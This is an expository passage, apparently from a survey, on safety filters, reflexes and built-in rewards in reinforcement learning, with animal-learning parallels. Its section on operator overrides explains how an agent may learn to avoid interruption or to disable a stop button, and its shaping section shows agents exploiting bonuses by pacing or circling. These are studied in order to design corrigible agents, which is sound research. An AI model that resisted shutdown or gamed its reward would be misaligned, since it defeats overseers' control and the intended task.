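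Yang and colleagues measured the effect of removing the filter. In their simulated world, an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and the start, goal and obstacle positions vary at random. They trained agents with and without the filter, and with and without a penalty for proposing unsafe velocities. Each figure is the share of 1,000 new environments in which the agent reached the goal.

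| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter clearly came to depend on it. It almost always succeeded with the filter in place, but after the filter was removed it did worse than an agent that had never had one.

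The formula for the correction explains why. The speed at which the robot moves away from the obstacle after the correction is

a·v_safe = a·v + (−αh − a·v) = −αh.

The learner's choice, a·v, has cancelled out. In the earlier example, the learner proposed to approach the wall at 1 m/s and the robot approached at 0.2 m/s, as it would have if the learner had proposed 3 m/s. Both proposals lead to the same next situation and the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that one is worse than the other. The slope that gradient training follows is zero in this direction, so training doesn't move the proposals back towards safety.

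The filter also kept the agent from ever hitting anything, so the agent never received the penalty of 1 for each collision. The agent without a filter did receive it, which probably explains why it was better at avoiding obstacles by itself. Both agents were also rewarded for getting closer to the goal, so the filtered agent could head straight for the goal and let the filter steer it around obstacles.

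This doesn't contradict the theorem. With the filter on, a policy that avoids obstacles can earn the same return as one that drives at them and relies on the filter to correct it. Both can be optimal, and the reward does not favor the one that would also work without the filter.

### When the missing signal hurts even with the filter on

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this loss of information "action aliasing". They proved that a learner with perfectly accurate value estimates would assign the same value to all unsafe actions that the filter maps to the same safe action. They also showed that this can spoil performance while the filter is still in place.

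Suppose the best action for the robot near the wall is to stop, which is safe, so the filter would allow it. If the learner proposes 1 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2 m/s. Small changes to the proposal don't change that speed, so the learner can't tell from the results that stopping would be better. In a simplified example with a small drone, Markgraf and colleagues applied 50 training updates to a policy that proposed unsafe actions. Its proposals never reached the safe range, and the corrected action was not the best safe one. Oh and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the best safe return remains available, but not that the learner will find it.

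Random variation in the robot's proposed speeds can help the learner discover that slower is better, because the override leaves the slowest proposals unchanged. If the proposals average 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, about 5% fall below 0.2 m/s and pass through unchanged. If they average 3 m/s with the same standard deviation, almost none are that slow.

Some designers make the filter the last layer of the policy and calculate slopes through it. This doesn't restore the signal, because v_safe does not change when the unsafe part of v changes. In experiments, Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage in this arrangement than when they treated the filter as part of the environment. A possible reason is that value estimates always contain some error, which can leave a slight slope where the true values are flat, whereas the slope through the filter is always exactly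 zero.

### A penalty for needing correction

The common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter has to act. A typical penalty is w × |v − v_safe|², where the designer picks the weight w. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.64 for the proposal of 1 m/s and 7.84 for the proposal of 3 m/s, even though the robot moves the same way in both cases. The learner now gains by proposing a slower approach. At 0.2 m/s the penalty reaches zero, and from there the learner can find out from the ordinary reward whether an even slower approach is better.

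Yang and colleagues used a penalty that grows with how severely the proposal breaks the rule. It raised success without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%. An agent trained with the penalty but no filter reached 91.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is eight successes in 1,000 tests, which could easily be chance.

The filter had a clearer effect in a harder version of the task, where random disturbances altered the agent's motion. The agent trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7% of tests run without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented accidents during training and made learning faster. These are good reasons to train with a filter even if the finished robot won't have one, but the agent needs the penalty to learn what the filter would otherwise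 hide.

Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with both parts in simulation and ran it without a filter in the real world. It steered around obstacles even when an operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where a robot trained with neither part caught its feet and stumbled. But the penalty is itself a hand-written reward, and a badly chosen one can cause its own problems.

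### Overrides by a human operator

A stop button pressed by a person is also an override. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to carry boxes in, which is more important and earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted the shutdowns to change its preferences. A more capable agent might learn to disable the button.

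Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Two classic methods both estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the value of the best action in the next situation).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes next).

Suppose a robot can stay inside, which is worth 6, or go outside, which earns nothing at once but leads to a situation where the best action, carrying a box, is worth 10. Half the time in that situation, an operator forces the robot to stop instead, which is worth 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

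Q-learning always uses the best next action, so its target for going outside is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa's target is 9 when the robot carries the box and 0 when the operator stops it, which averages 4.5. Staying in is worth 6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in. Sarsa also creates an incentive to disable the button, because that would raise the value of going outside from 4.5 to 9, while under Q-learning the value is 9 either way.

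Orseau and Armstrong proved more generally that, under certain conditions, Q-learning ends up with the policy it would have learned without interruptions, while Sarsa may not. Q-learning needs no correction, but they repaired Sarsa by calculating its target from an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen, even if the operator forced a different one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a related repair, a corrective reward that cancels the override's effect on Sarsa's update. In the example, this reward would add the missing 9 to the target each time the operator stopped the robot.

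If the operator will go on stopping the robot half the time, 4.5 is the true value of going outside, and the Sarsa robot collects more reward by staying in. Orseau and Armstrong call its behaviour biased because they want the robot to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. With a permanent safety filter, the designer usually wants the agent to plan for the corrections, because they will keep happening.

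Q-learning can produce either result, depending on what the program records. Orseau and Armstrong record the forced action as the robot's own, so the robot learns that stopping is worth 0 and that carrying a box is still worth 10. If the program instead records "carry" each time the operator stops the robot, the estimate for carrying falls to 5, the average of 10 and 0. The target for going outside then becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, the same as for Sarsa. Treating the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, has this effect.

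The guarantee for Q-learning has a condition that most reflexes and filters break. If an override always takes over in some situation, the agent can never try its own actions there and may never learn what they are worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail at random, and make these failures rarer over time. In one of their schedules, an interruption takes effect with a probability of at least 1 − 1/ln t after t steps, which is at least about 93% after a million steps. Whether the remaining 7% risk of failure is acceptable depends on the danger. It might be for stopping a warehouse robot in the rain, but not for stopping one at the edge of a cliff.

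The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume finitely many situations, each reachable from any other. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, as many robot learners do, are equally easy to repair. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extended the analysis from interruptions to a broad class of changes to an agent's actions, and from value learning to methods such as evolution strategies.

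### Training agents to work with their filter

Dependence on the filter matters less if the filter is going to stay. The bigger risk is that the agent and the filter work against each other. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Turning Safety into Competence*, using four-legged robots that compete to reach a touchdown line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

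They first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the players with this filter in place. For comparison, they trained other players without a filter, using four standard safety methods, and tested each one with and without the filter. This table gives the share of games won in the version where one robot attacks and the other defends.

| How the player trained | No filter in play | Filter in play |
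|---|---|---|
| With the filter | not reported | 77.5% |
| Training episode ended at any violation | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty that adjusted itself during training | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Limit on the expected number of violations | 22.3% | 30.6% |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four players worse at the game. Wu and colleagues explain that these players had never learned to work with it. In some situations they kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting them. In a version where both robots had the same task, adding the filter after training changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points in either direction. The player that trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games, compared with 56.0% for the best of the others.

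Wu and colleagues gave no penalty for triggering the filter. Action aliasing still hides the difference between unsafe proposals, but the players could learn to avoid situations that led to interruptions that would hurt them, because a player that the filter brakes at the wrong moment loses ground and eventually loses the game. This seems to be enough when the filter will be present in every match.

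They also tested the robots against a human opponent, with ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. The robot that trained with the filter succeeded in seven rounds in each role. The next best succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender, a difference too small to mean much.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated car that circles as fast as it can inside fixed limits. The driving policy averaged a return of 19.20 when it trained through the filter, but 8.96 when it trained without experiencing the filter's corrections. A new policy trained with a finished, fixed filter reached 18.46. The filter and the policy therefore don't have to develop together, as long as the policy trains with the filter it will later use. On the humanoid robot's ordinary walking task, an unfiltered policy stayed safe in 80% of episodes. The policy and filter together stayed safe in 99.95%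 and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's return.

Both methods need a simulator in which a robot can fail many times while the filter is learning. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these failures in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Their program starts with some recorded data and learns a model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. It then trains a filter inside this model to keep the robot away from failures and from situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. The robot collects more data with the filter on, which improves the model, so the next filter can be less strict.

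Eisele and colleagues tried this on a pole balanced on a moving cart and on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten runs of each. The number of failures during training was at least a hundred times lower than with the other methods, but a learner with no safety mechanism consistently performed better on the task. The walker's performance started well and then stopped improving, and they suggest that the region where the model is certain grew too slowly. This fits the theorem, which guarantees full performance only if the filter blocks no safe actions. A filter that also blocks everything unfamiliar keeps the learner away from some good actions until there is enough data to show that they are safe.

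### A learned driver with a safety layer

Driving suits this arrangement because a learner can't be allowed to learn by crashing on a public road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that drifts around bends with its rear tyres sliding. A neural network proposes how sharply the car should turn and estimates the road's grip. The filter predicts the car's path over the next few moments and finds the turn closest to the proposal that keeps the car on the track and within its physical limits. A conventional controller then works out the steering and drive force. The filter runs during both training and use, as the theorem requires. The simulated car followed its path more accurately than one with a conventional planner and needed less computing time.

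The example also shows that the theorem's other conditions are hard to meet on a road. Zhou and colleagues identify tyre forces as the main source of error in their model of the car, because grip changes with the road surface and tyre wear. A filter that predicts the car's path from such a model can be too strict on a dry road and too permissive on a wet one. The reward also has no penalty for the size of the filter's correction, so by Markgraf and colleagues' analysis, the network may keep proposing turns that are too sharp, and there would be no reason to trust it with the filter off.

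## When does a fixed reflex defeat a learned goal?

A safety filter need not reduce performance if the best policy never calls for the actions it blocks. Conflict is harder to avoid when a task requires a movement that a reflex prevents, such as driving right up to another robot. The result then depends on how much weight the arbitration rule gives to the reflex. Researchers can vary that weight directly in simulated agents but can only infer it in animals. Some trained animals behave as though their instincts outweighed what they had learned.

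### Two robots that have to share a food zone

Montes-Gonzalez's two simulated robots face this conflict. They share a 1 m square arena with a circular food zone that is 20 cm across and has room for both. Each robot is 7.4 cm wide and its obstacle sensors reach 7 cm, so two robots on the food will often detect each other. Each robot can also send a one-bit signal, and its partner perceives the direction it comes from. A robot that signals only while on the food can therefore guide its partner there.

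The versions with reflexes use an arbitration scheme modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures that help animals choose between actions. Three components can control the wheels. The first explores by driving forward with a random turn that changes every one to three seconds, the second is the obstacle-avoidance rule, and the third is the neural network. Each component has a priority, which is a weighted sum of four signals: the obstacle detector, the network's bid for control, and two internal variables called fear and hunger. The component with the highest priority drives the robot.

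Montes-Gonzalez set the weights by hand in two versions, one with an extra component that stops the robot when it is on the food. In a third version, evolution adjusted both the network's own weights and the 17 numbers that govern the selection, starting close to the hand-set values. The scores are the share of time a robot spent on the food in 100 new one-minute episodes.

| Version | Runs | Average score |
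|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 3 | 0.587 |
| Explore and avoid, priorities set by hand | 1 | 0.257 |
| Explore, avoid and stop on food, priorities set by hand | 1 | 0.336 |
| Explore and avoid, evolved priorities | 3 | 0.362 |

The network alone kept each robot on the food for 13.5 more seconds per minute than the version with evolved priorities. The three runs of each version differed from each other by less than two seconds, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

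One of the two causes Montes-Gonzalez found is that the avoidance rule responds to the partner as it would to a wall. In the version that scored 0.257, the rule took over in 12% of the steps a robot spent on the food with its partner nearby, and never when the partner was far away. Both robots were on the food together only 4.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 49% for the network alone. However, an avoidance action came before only 5 of the 46 times a robot left the food. That count leaves out robots that the rule turned back before they reached the food, but it suggests that the partner was not the main problem.

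Interrupted searches seem to do more of the harm. The built-in components took control in about a third of all steps, almost always while the robot was away from the food. A network steering towards its partner's signal loses its course whenever a random turn replaces its output. Delays in the search lower the score considerably in this task. In a further run without reflexes, Montes-Gonzalez gave the network a compass pointing to the food and the score rose to 0.928, so robots without a compass lose most of their time before they find the food.

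Frequent switching between components doesn't explain the losses. In a separate test with two equally matched components and noisy input, the arbitration scheme switched only twice in 1,000 steps, compared with 500 times for a rule that picked the higher-priority component. Even when switching is rare, a reflex spoils the search if it keeps control of the wheels at the wrong moment.

### What happened when evolution set the priorities

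Three of the weights moved in the same direction in all three runs with evolved priorities.

| Weight | Set by hand | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector → avoidance | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Obstacle detector → network | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Hunger → exploration | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

With the hand-set weights, a full-strength obstacle reading adds 0.9 to the priority of avoidance and subtracts 0.3 from the network's, a shift of 1.2 in favour of avoidance. Evolution reduced this shift to 0.99, 0.63 and 0.52. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that the network regained control during evolution because the reflexes were interfering.

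This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A number that drifted at random would have a one in four chance of moving the same way in all three runs, so about four of the 17 would do so by chance. The pattern is more persuasive because all three changes favour the network, but another weight moved the other way. In two of the runs, the network's bid for control also came to raise the priority of avoidance. By the end, the network was in control 38% to 69% of the time, not clearly more than in the version with hand-set priorities.

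Evolution could have lowered the reflexes' weights until the network always overrode them, and the robots should then have scored about as well as those controlled by the network alone. It didn't get that far in 150 generations. As with the wrong lean in the corridor, a search that can cancel a bad starting point may still fail to do so in the time available.

The reflexes may also have affected what the networks learned. With evolved priorities, one run in three developed a useful signal, which was worth 3.7 seconds per robot. With the network alone, two runs in three did, and the signal that marked the food was worth 7.7 seconds. Montes-Gonzalez doesn't report testing the networks from the reflex versions with their reflexes switched off, so we don't know how much of the lost time that would have recovered.

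The experiment covers one task, one type of network, one evolutionary method and one arbitration scheme, all in simulation and with at most three runs per version. The task makes a conflict with the avoidance rule almost inevitable, because success requires two robots to stay close together. The same rule might save time for a robot that searches alone. Brooks's layered robot could have resolved the conflict, since its higher layers could suppress avoidance when necessary. Montes-Gonzalez suggests having the arbitration scheme choose among several learned components instead of fixed ones.

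### A fear reflex with an adjustable weight

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, varied the weight of a reflex directly. Their simulated agent crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal worth 1. Some squares are painful and cost 0.1, and 10% of moves go astray. An ordinary learner estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in square s, counting both reward and pain. A second system estimates only the pain to come, V(s), and uses it to favour withdrawal. The agent scores its options as follows:

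- withdrawing: (1 − ω) × Q(s, withdraw) + ω × V(s)
- any other action: (1 − ω) × Q(s, a)

The arbitration weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest score. Let D be the amount by which the learner prefers its best action to withdrawing. The reflex then wins when ωV is greater than (1 − ω)D, which means that

ω > D / (D + V).

If D is 0.4 and the expected pain V is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.44, so the learned preference determines the action at ω = 0.1 and the reflex determines it at 0.5 and 0.9. The threshold changes from square to square, so the same ω can override a weak learned preference on one square but not a strong one on another.

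Mahajan and colleagues compared constant weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with one that depends on uncertainty. After each step, the program measures the prediction error δ, which is the difference between what the learner expected and what it got. It keeps a running average Ω of the size of these errors and sets ω from it:

Ω ← 0.94 × Ω + 0.06 × |δ|

ω = 6.5 × Ω, up to a maximum of 1.

When the average error is 0.1, ω is 0.65. If learning reduces the error to 0.05, ω falls to about 0.33. In the main grid, ω settled at 0.42 because the moves that went astray kept causing surprises.

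In ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, raising the constant weight to 0.5 reduced the average total pain but increased the average number of steps to the goal. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because the reflex kept driving it away from the route and an episode lasted until it found the goal. The changing weight was almost as safe as a constant 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

The comparison somewhat favours the changing weight, because Mahajan and colleagues searched for good values of its two settings in each environment but used round numbers for the three constant weights. They claim only that some settings ease the conflict between safety and speed, although further simulations suggested that the exact values were not critical. The reflex was also unusually well suited to its surroundings. They first trained it in the same grid, with the pain but without the reward, to find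 out which way it should push the agent in each square. They treat this training as a stand-in for evolution.

### How a constant reflex hides a reward

A reflex can also change what the learner comes to prefer. Mahajan and colleagues showed this in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and a reward of 1 on the right. To reach the larger reward, agents had to cross painful squares with a total penalty of at least 0.5. With higher constant weights on the reflex, agents went right less often and never learned high values for the squares leading to the larger reward.

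A reflex can defeat a learned goal because value spreads backwards slowly from the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the first visit to a reward of 1 gives the last step before it a value of 0.1. On the second visit, the step before that gets 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. The agent has to make the whole trip many times before the value at the left-right junction reflects the reward. But it meets the pain on the way in, before it has seen any reward. If a reflex turns it back there, the value of going right stays low. D then stays small, so the reflex wins again on the next visit, even at a moderate ω.

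The agent visits the right side too rarely to learn its value. This problem differs from the missing signal behind a safety filter, because nothing prevents the agent from going right, and its Q-learning algorithm can learn correctly from actions that a reflex chose.

The mistake lost the agent little in this maze, because the right-hand reward was only slightly better after accounting for the pain and the delay. An agent without the reflex chose the two sides about equally often. Mahajan and colleagues also see a benefit in the agent's caution. An ordinary learner adds rewards and punishments together, so a large enough gain can outweigh any injury. A separate memory of pain that later rewards can't erase helps limit losses, which is useful to an animal or robot that might not survive to collect the gain.

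Extreme caution can increase pain as well as delay. In a second maze, three routes to the goal involved different amounts of pain. Agents suffered less as the constant weight rose to 0.7, but higher weights could increase both their pain and the number of steps they took. Agents with these higher weights tried to stay on painless squares while they looked for the reward, and the longer they wandered, the more often a stray move took them onto a painful one.

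### Does fear fade with uncertainty in people?

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for a similar changing weight in people. Twenty-eight volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets met a series of jellyfish in four colours. They had to touch each jellyfish or pull their hand back, and might then get an electric shock. With two of the colours, the right action avoided the shock 80% of the time and the wrong one only 20%. With the other two, the shock came half the time during the first 120 trials, whatever the volunteers did, and after that the same 80% and 20% odds applied. If fear has more influence when outcomes are uncertain, people should have pulled back needlessly more often in the first half.

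The volunteers learned the task, receiving an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials, compared with 120 expected from guessing. Direct measures of their tendency to pull back showed no significant effect, so the support for a changing weight comes from statistical models of their choices. A model in which ω changed with uncertainty fitted the data better than one with a constant ω, whether or not reaction times were included. But the largest single improvement in fit came from adding a constant general tendency, which in most people favoured touching the jellyfish.

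Uncertainty also only fell during the experiment, so anything else that changes with practice, such as getting used to the shocks, could have produced similar results. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would include colours that became less predictable. They also accept that a single learner with a stronger dislike of punishment and no separate fear system might behave similarly.

A different experiment gives more direct evidence that human caution responds to its consequences. Bach (2016), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, had 38 people collect tokens in a computer game while a "predator" slept nearby. People typically hesitate before they approach a token under threat. One group started each turn in a safe place, where hesitating added no danger. The other group started outside it, where the predator could catch them while they waited. The exposed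 group hesitated for about 150 milliseconds less. Their delay fell from 404 to 358 milliseconds between the first and second of six blocks, while the other group's hardly changed. The hesitation is therefore at least partly learned. A built-in tendency that weakens when it does harm is much less likely to defeat a goal than one that stays constant.

### Trained animals that drifted back to instinct

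Some animal reflexes persist even when they make the animal lose its food. The best-known cases come from Keller and Marian Breland, who had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows, advertisements and zoos. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a series of training failures that the learning theory of the time couldn't explain.

The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. When they required two coins, the raccoon held on to them, rubbed them together for minutes at a time and dipped them into the box without letting go. Raccoons rub and wash food in much the same way, perhaps to remove the shell from a crayfish. The rubbing never earned any food, but it got steadily worse, and they gave up the exhibit.

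Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", and at first did so quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along with its snout and tossing them in the air, as pigs do when they root for food. In the end a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about 1.8 m and no longer earned enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier made the behaviour worse. The Brelands called this pattern "instinctive drift".

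These are practitioners' reports, without control groups or systematic counts, and the Brelands picked their failures from a career of mostly successful training. In one task, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide, and only about 20% failed, because they dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor instead.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, ran a controlled experiment on a similar conflict. He put 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight alley with a food cup that moved in the same direction as they did. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If such a chick walked 10 cm towards the cup, the gap grew by 10 cm, and if it walked 10 cm away, the gap shrank by 10 cm, so it could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could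 reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. In one version only the cup moved, and in the other everything else the chick could see moved with the cup.

| What moved | Cup moved twice as far as the chick | Cup moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 35% success | 99% success |
| Everything in view | 22% success | 94% success |

Most chicks in the reversed alley kept chasing the cup, which drove it away. When Hershberger switched off the mechanism, they reached the cup in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were able to walk to food.

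When only the cup moved, the chicks in the reversed alley improved at first and then got worse. They learned to walk to a strip of glitter tape that marked where they and the cup would meet, but later they began to turn towards the cup too early, which sent it away again. One chick in the other reversed group got round this by facing the side wall, stepping sideways until it was level with the tape, and only then lowering its head to eat. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it looked at the cup too soon, it chased the cup away like the others.

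*Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* (Watson, de Wit and colleagues, 2012) attributes the chicks' failure to a Pavlovian tendency to approach anything that signals food. Hershberger thought instead that a chick chooses what it wants to see grow larger, and its muscles then automatically reduce the difference between what it wants to see and what it sees now. In the reversed alley, this correction increases the difference, which triggers more correction. Both explanations assume a fixed link between wanting the food and walking towards it. The experiment doesn't prove that the chicks could never have replaced that link, because the ones that kept failing had very few successes to learn from.

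### Pigeons that peck away their own food

Pigeons provide a simpler case that researchers can model with equations. If a small light regularly comes on just before food arrives, pigeons begin to peck the light, even though they would get the food without pecking. In the original experiment by Brown and Jenkins, 68 of 70 pigeons did so within 160 trials, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. In 1969, Williams and Williams changed one rule so that pecking the light cancelled the food. Most of their pigeons pecked less but didn't stop, and they lost a lot of food.

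In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams showed the same pigeons a red light, where pecking cancelled the food, and a white light, where pecking had no effect on the food. The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, but they kept pecking despite it.

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) explained the behaviour with the weighting rule that Mahajan and colleagues later adapted for fear. Holding back earns 1 and pecking earns 0, so the learner comes to prefer holding back by D = 1. The reflex favours pecking with a strength of ωv, where v is the average amount of food per trial. Pecking scores higher when ωv exceeds 1 − ω. With ω = 0.8, this happens whenever the bird gets food on more than a quarter of trials, but with ω = 0.2 it can never happen, because v would have to exceed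 4 and can be at most 1.

Each peck cancels a meal, which lowers v and weakens the reflex, and each meal strengthens it again, so the behaviour settles at a balance. In Dayan and colleagues' simulation, where the choice is partly random, the bird with ω = 0.8 ends up holding back on just under 40% of trials, and the bird with ω = 0.2 on about 95%. At ω = 2/3, the bird holds back on exactly half.

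This model may also explain why the Brelands' animals got worse with practice. At the start v is zero, so the reflex has no strength. It grows, and interferes with the task, only as the animal learns that the light or the coin leads to food. The model also fits the effect of hunger, if hunger makes food worth more. For the bird with ω = 0.8, doubling the reward reduces the share of trials on which it holds back, from about 38% to 34%. If ω is below two thirds, a larger reward improves performance instead. The pigs' behaviour therefore looks like that of an animal with a heavily weighted instinct, although nobody fitted the model to pigs.

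Dayan and colleagues applied the same rule to an agent crossing a maze to reach food when a light associated with food comes on elsewhere. With a small ω, the agent's path hardly changes. With a moderate ω, the effect depends on where the agent starts. With a large ω, it visits the light first from almost any starting point.

### Two systems, or two kinds of pigeon?

Later data cast doubt on the original result. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, Sanabria and colleagues (2006) gave 12 pigeons 17 to 27 sessions in which pecking cancelled the food. Some of the birds had already spent 168 to 237 sessions pecking the light without any penalty. Pecking almost disappeared in every group, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute, close to the rate expected from birds with no reason to peck.

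*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) tries to explain both results with one model. The model adds together the outputs of two learning systems, using a weight set for each bird. One system learns what each action leads to and plans ahead, so it discovers that a peck cancels the food. The other attaches value to objects, such as the light or the food tray, regardless of what the bird did. Since food often follows the light, the light becomes valuable and attracts pecks.

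With a weight of 0.9 on the object-based system, simulated pigeons lost almost half their food and never stopped pecking. With a weight of 0.2, they made a few exploratory pecks and then held back. Rats show a similar split. Some approach a signal for food, while others go to where the food will appear. On this account, Williams and Williams happened to have mostly birds with a high weight on the object-based system, and Sanabria and colleagues had birds with a low weight. One of the original pigeons collected more than 90% of its food, so individual birds differ.

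The model also reproduces an experiment in which the pigeons had a second light that they could peck without losing food. Although the birds had trouble suppressing the pecking reflex, they easily redirected most of their pecks to the harmless light, and they soon switched when the experimenters swapped the two lights' roles. In the model, the harmless light gains a higher value and becomes more attractive because food always follows it, while food follows the other light only when the bird doesn't peck.

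Lesaint and colleagues suggest that differences between birds may explain the conflicting results, but the evidence doesn't rule out other explanations. In the original experiment a peck switched the light off at once, while in the later one the light stayed on for a fixed time. The model uses the same simulated task for both. Lesaint and colleagues also chose the weights by hand to match the general pattern, because the published data weren't precise enough for an automatic fit. A direct test would be to sort pigeons by whether they approach the light or the food tray, then introduce the penalty and see which ones keep pecking.

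### Why animals have such reflexes, and what engineers can take from them

One objection to all these cases is that the experimenters created the conflict. Outside a laboratory, food doesn't retreat when a chick walks towards it. Bach notes that a fixed response can be adaptive if its consequences are usually favourable in an animal's natural habitat. Learning also has drawbacks, and Dayan and Seymour suggest in *Values and actions in aversion* that this is why evolution gave animals responses that are powerful and ready to use but inflexible.

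Reflexes often help learning too. Dayan and colleagues point out that pigeons take less time to start pecking a light reliably when it is paired with food than when they are rewarded only for pecking. In their model, a reflex speeds up learning when it favours the rewarded action, for the same reason that it spoils learning when it favours the wrong one. Lesaint and colleagues think the two systems evolved to cooperate. A predator that reacts to its prey's shadow gains time over one that waits to see the whole animal.

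This defence depends on how widely a reflex has worked. Dayan and colleagues expect ω, the reflex's weight, to be fairly high in animals because evolution has refined these responses over a very long time. An engineer's avoidance rule has no such record. It may have worked well on robots that operate alone and then fail on the first task that needs two of them, so an engineer has less reason to give it a high fixed weight.

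Animal experiments are also poor evidence of how much harm a reflex does. Nobody can raise a pigeon without its tendency to peck and see how well it learns, but Montes-Gonzalez could run the same network with and without reflexes. Researchers can only infer a bird's ω from its behaviour, whereas a robot's designer can read and change it. The pigeons and chicks were given tasks designed to set instinct against reward, so their failure rates don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

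The animal studies show that a learner can respond to a penalty and still keep losing reward to a reflex, and that this problem can start late. A trainer who stopped watching the pigs after the first good week would have recorded a success, so a robot with a permanent reflex needs testing long after it seems to have learned its task.

The trainers' solutions may be useful too. When Breland and Breland wanted a chicken to stand still on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, more than half of the birds scratched at the floor instead, so the Brelands added a tune and presented a "dancing chicken". Other chickens learned to hit a ball with a small bat but chased the ball all over the field as soon as the Brelands removed their cage, so the Brelands put the cage back. In both cases they changed the surroundings and left the instinct alone. A similar solution for the two robots might be a larger food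 zone, where they could stay out of range of each other's obstacle sensors.

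## What goes wrong when the built-in part is a reward?

A built-in reward changes the agent's learned values, which rank some actions above others, and deleting the reward after training doesn't undo this. A reflex that turns a robot away from its food, by contrast, doesn't change the robot's learned goal. If an engineer switches the reflex off, the network can steer the robot to the food again, as far as it has learned how.

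The penalty for triggering a safety filter was a built-in reward that worked well. A system given a bonus for making progress can learn to pursue the bonus instead of the goal, even though the bonus looks as harmless as the penalty.

### A bonus that rewards pacing

Suppose an agent in a corridor is one step from a goal worth 2. To guide it, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal and no penalty for stepping away. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent finishes, it earns 2 + 1 = 3 and the episode ends. If it steps away and back for ever, it earns nothing on each step away and 1 on each step back:

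0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0 + 0.9³ × 1 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74.

With the built-in reward, the policy that earns the most reward paces back and forth and never reaches the goal. Better training makes this worse, because a stronger learner is more likely to find this policy.

A smaller bonus would help in this case. With a bonus of b, finishing earns 2 + b and pacing earns 4.74b, so pacing earns more only if b is above about 0.54. But if the designer raises the discount factor to 0.99, pacing earns about 49.7b, which is more than finishing earns whenever b is above about 0.04. A harmless bonus can therefore become harmful when someone changes an unrelated setting.

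Making the goal more valuable doesn't always help. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example with a goal worth 100 and no discounting. Each step has a reward of -1, and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3. One step forward and one step back therefore bring a net gain of 1, so an agent that repeats them enough times earns more than it would by reaching the goal, however much the goal is worth.

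In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

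### The shaping theorem

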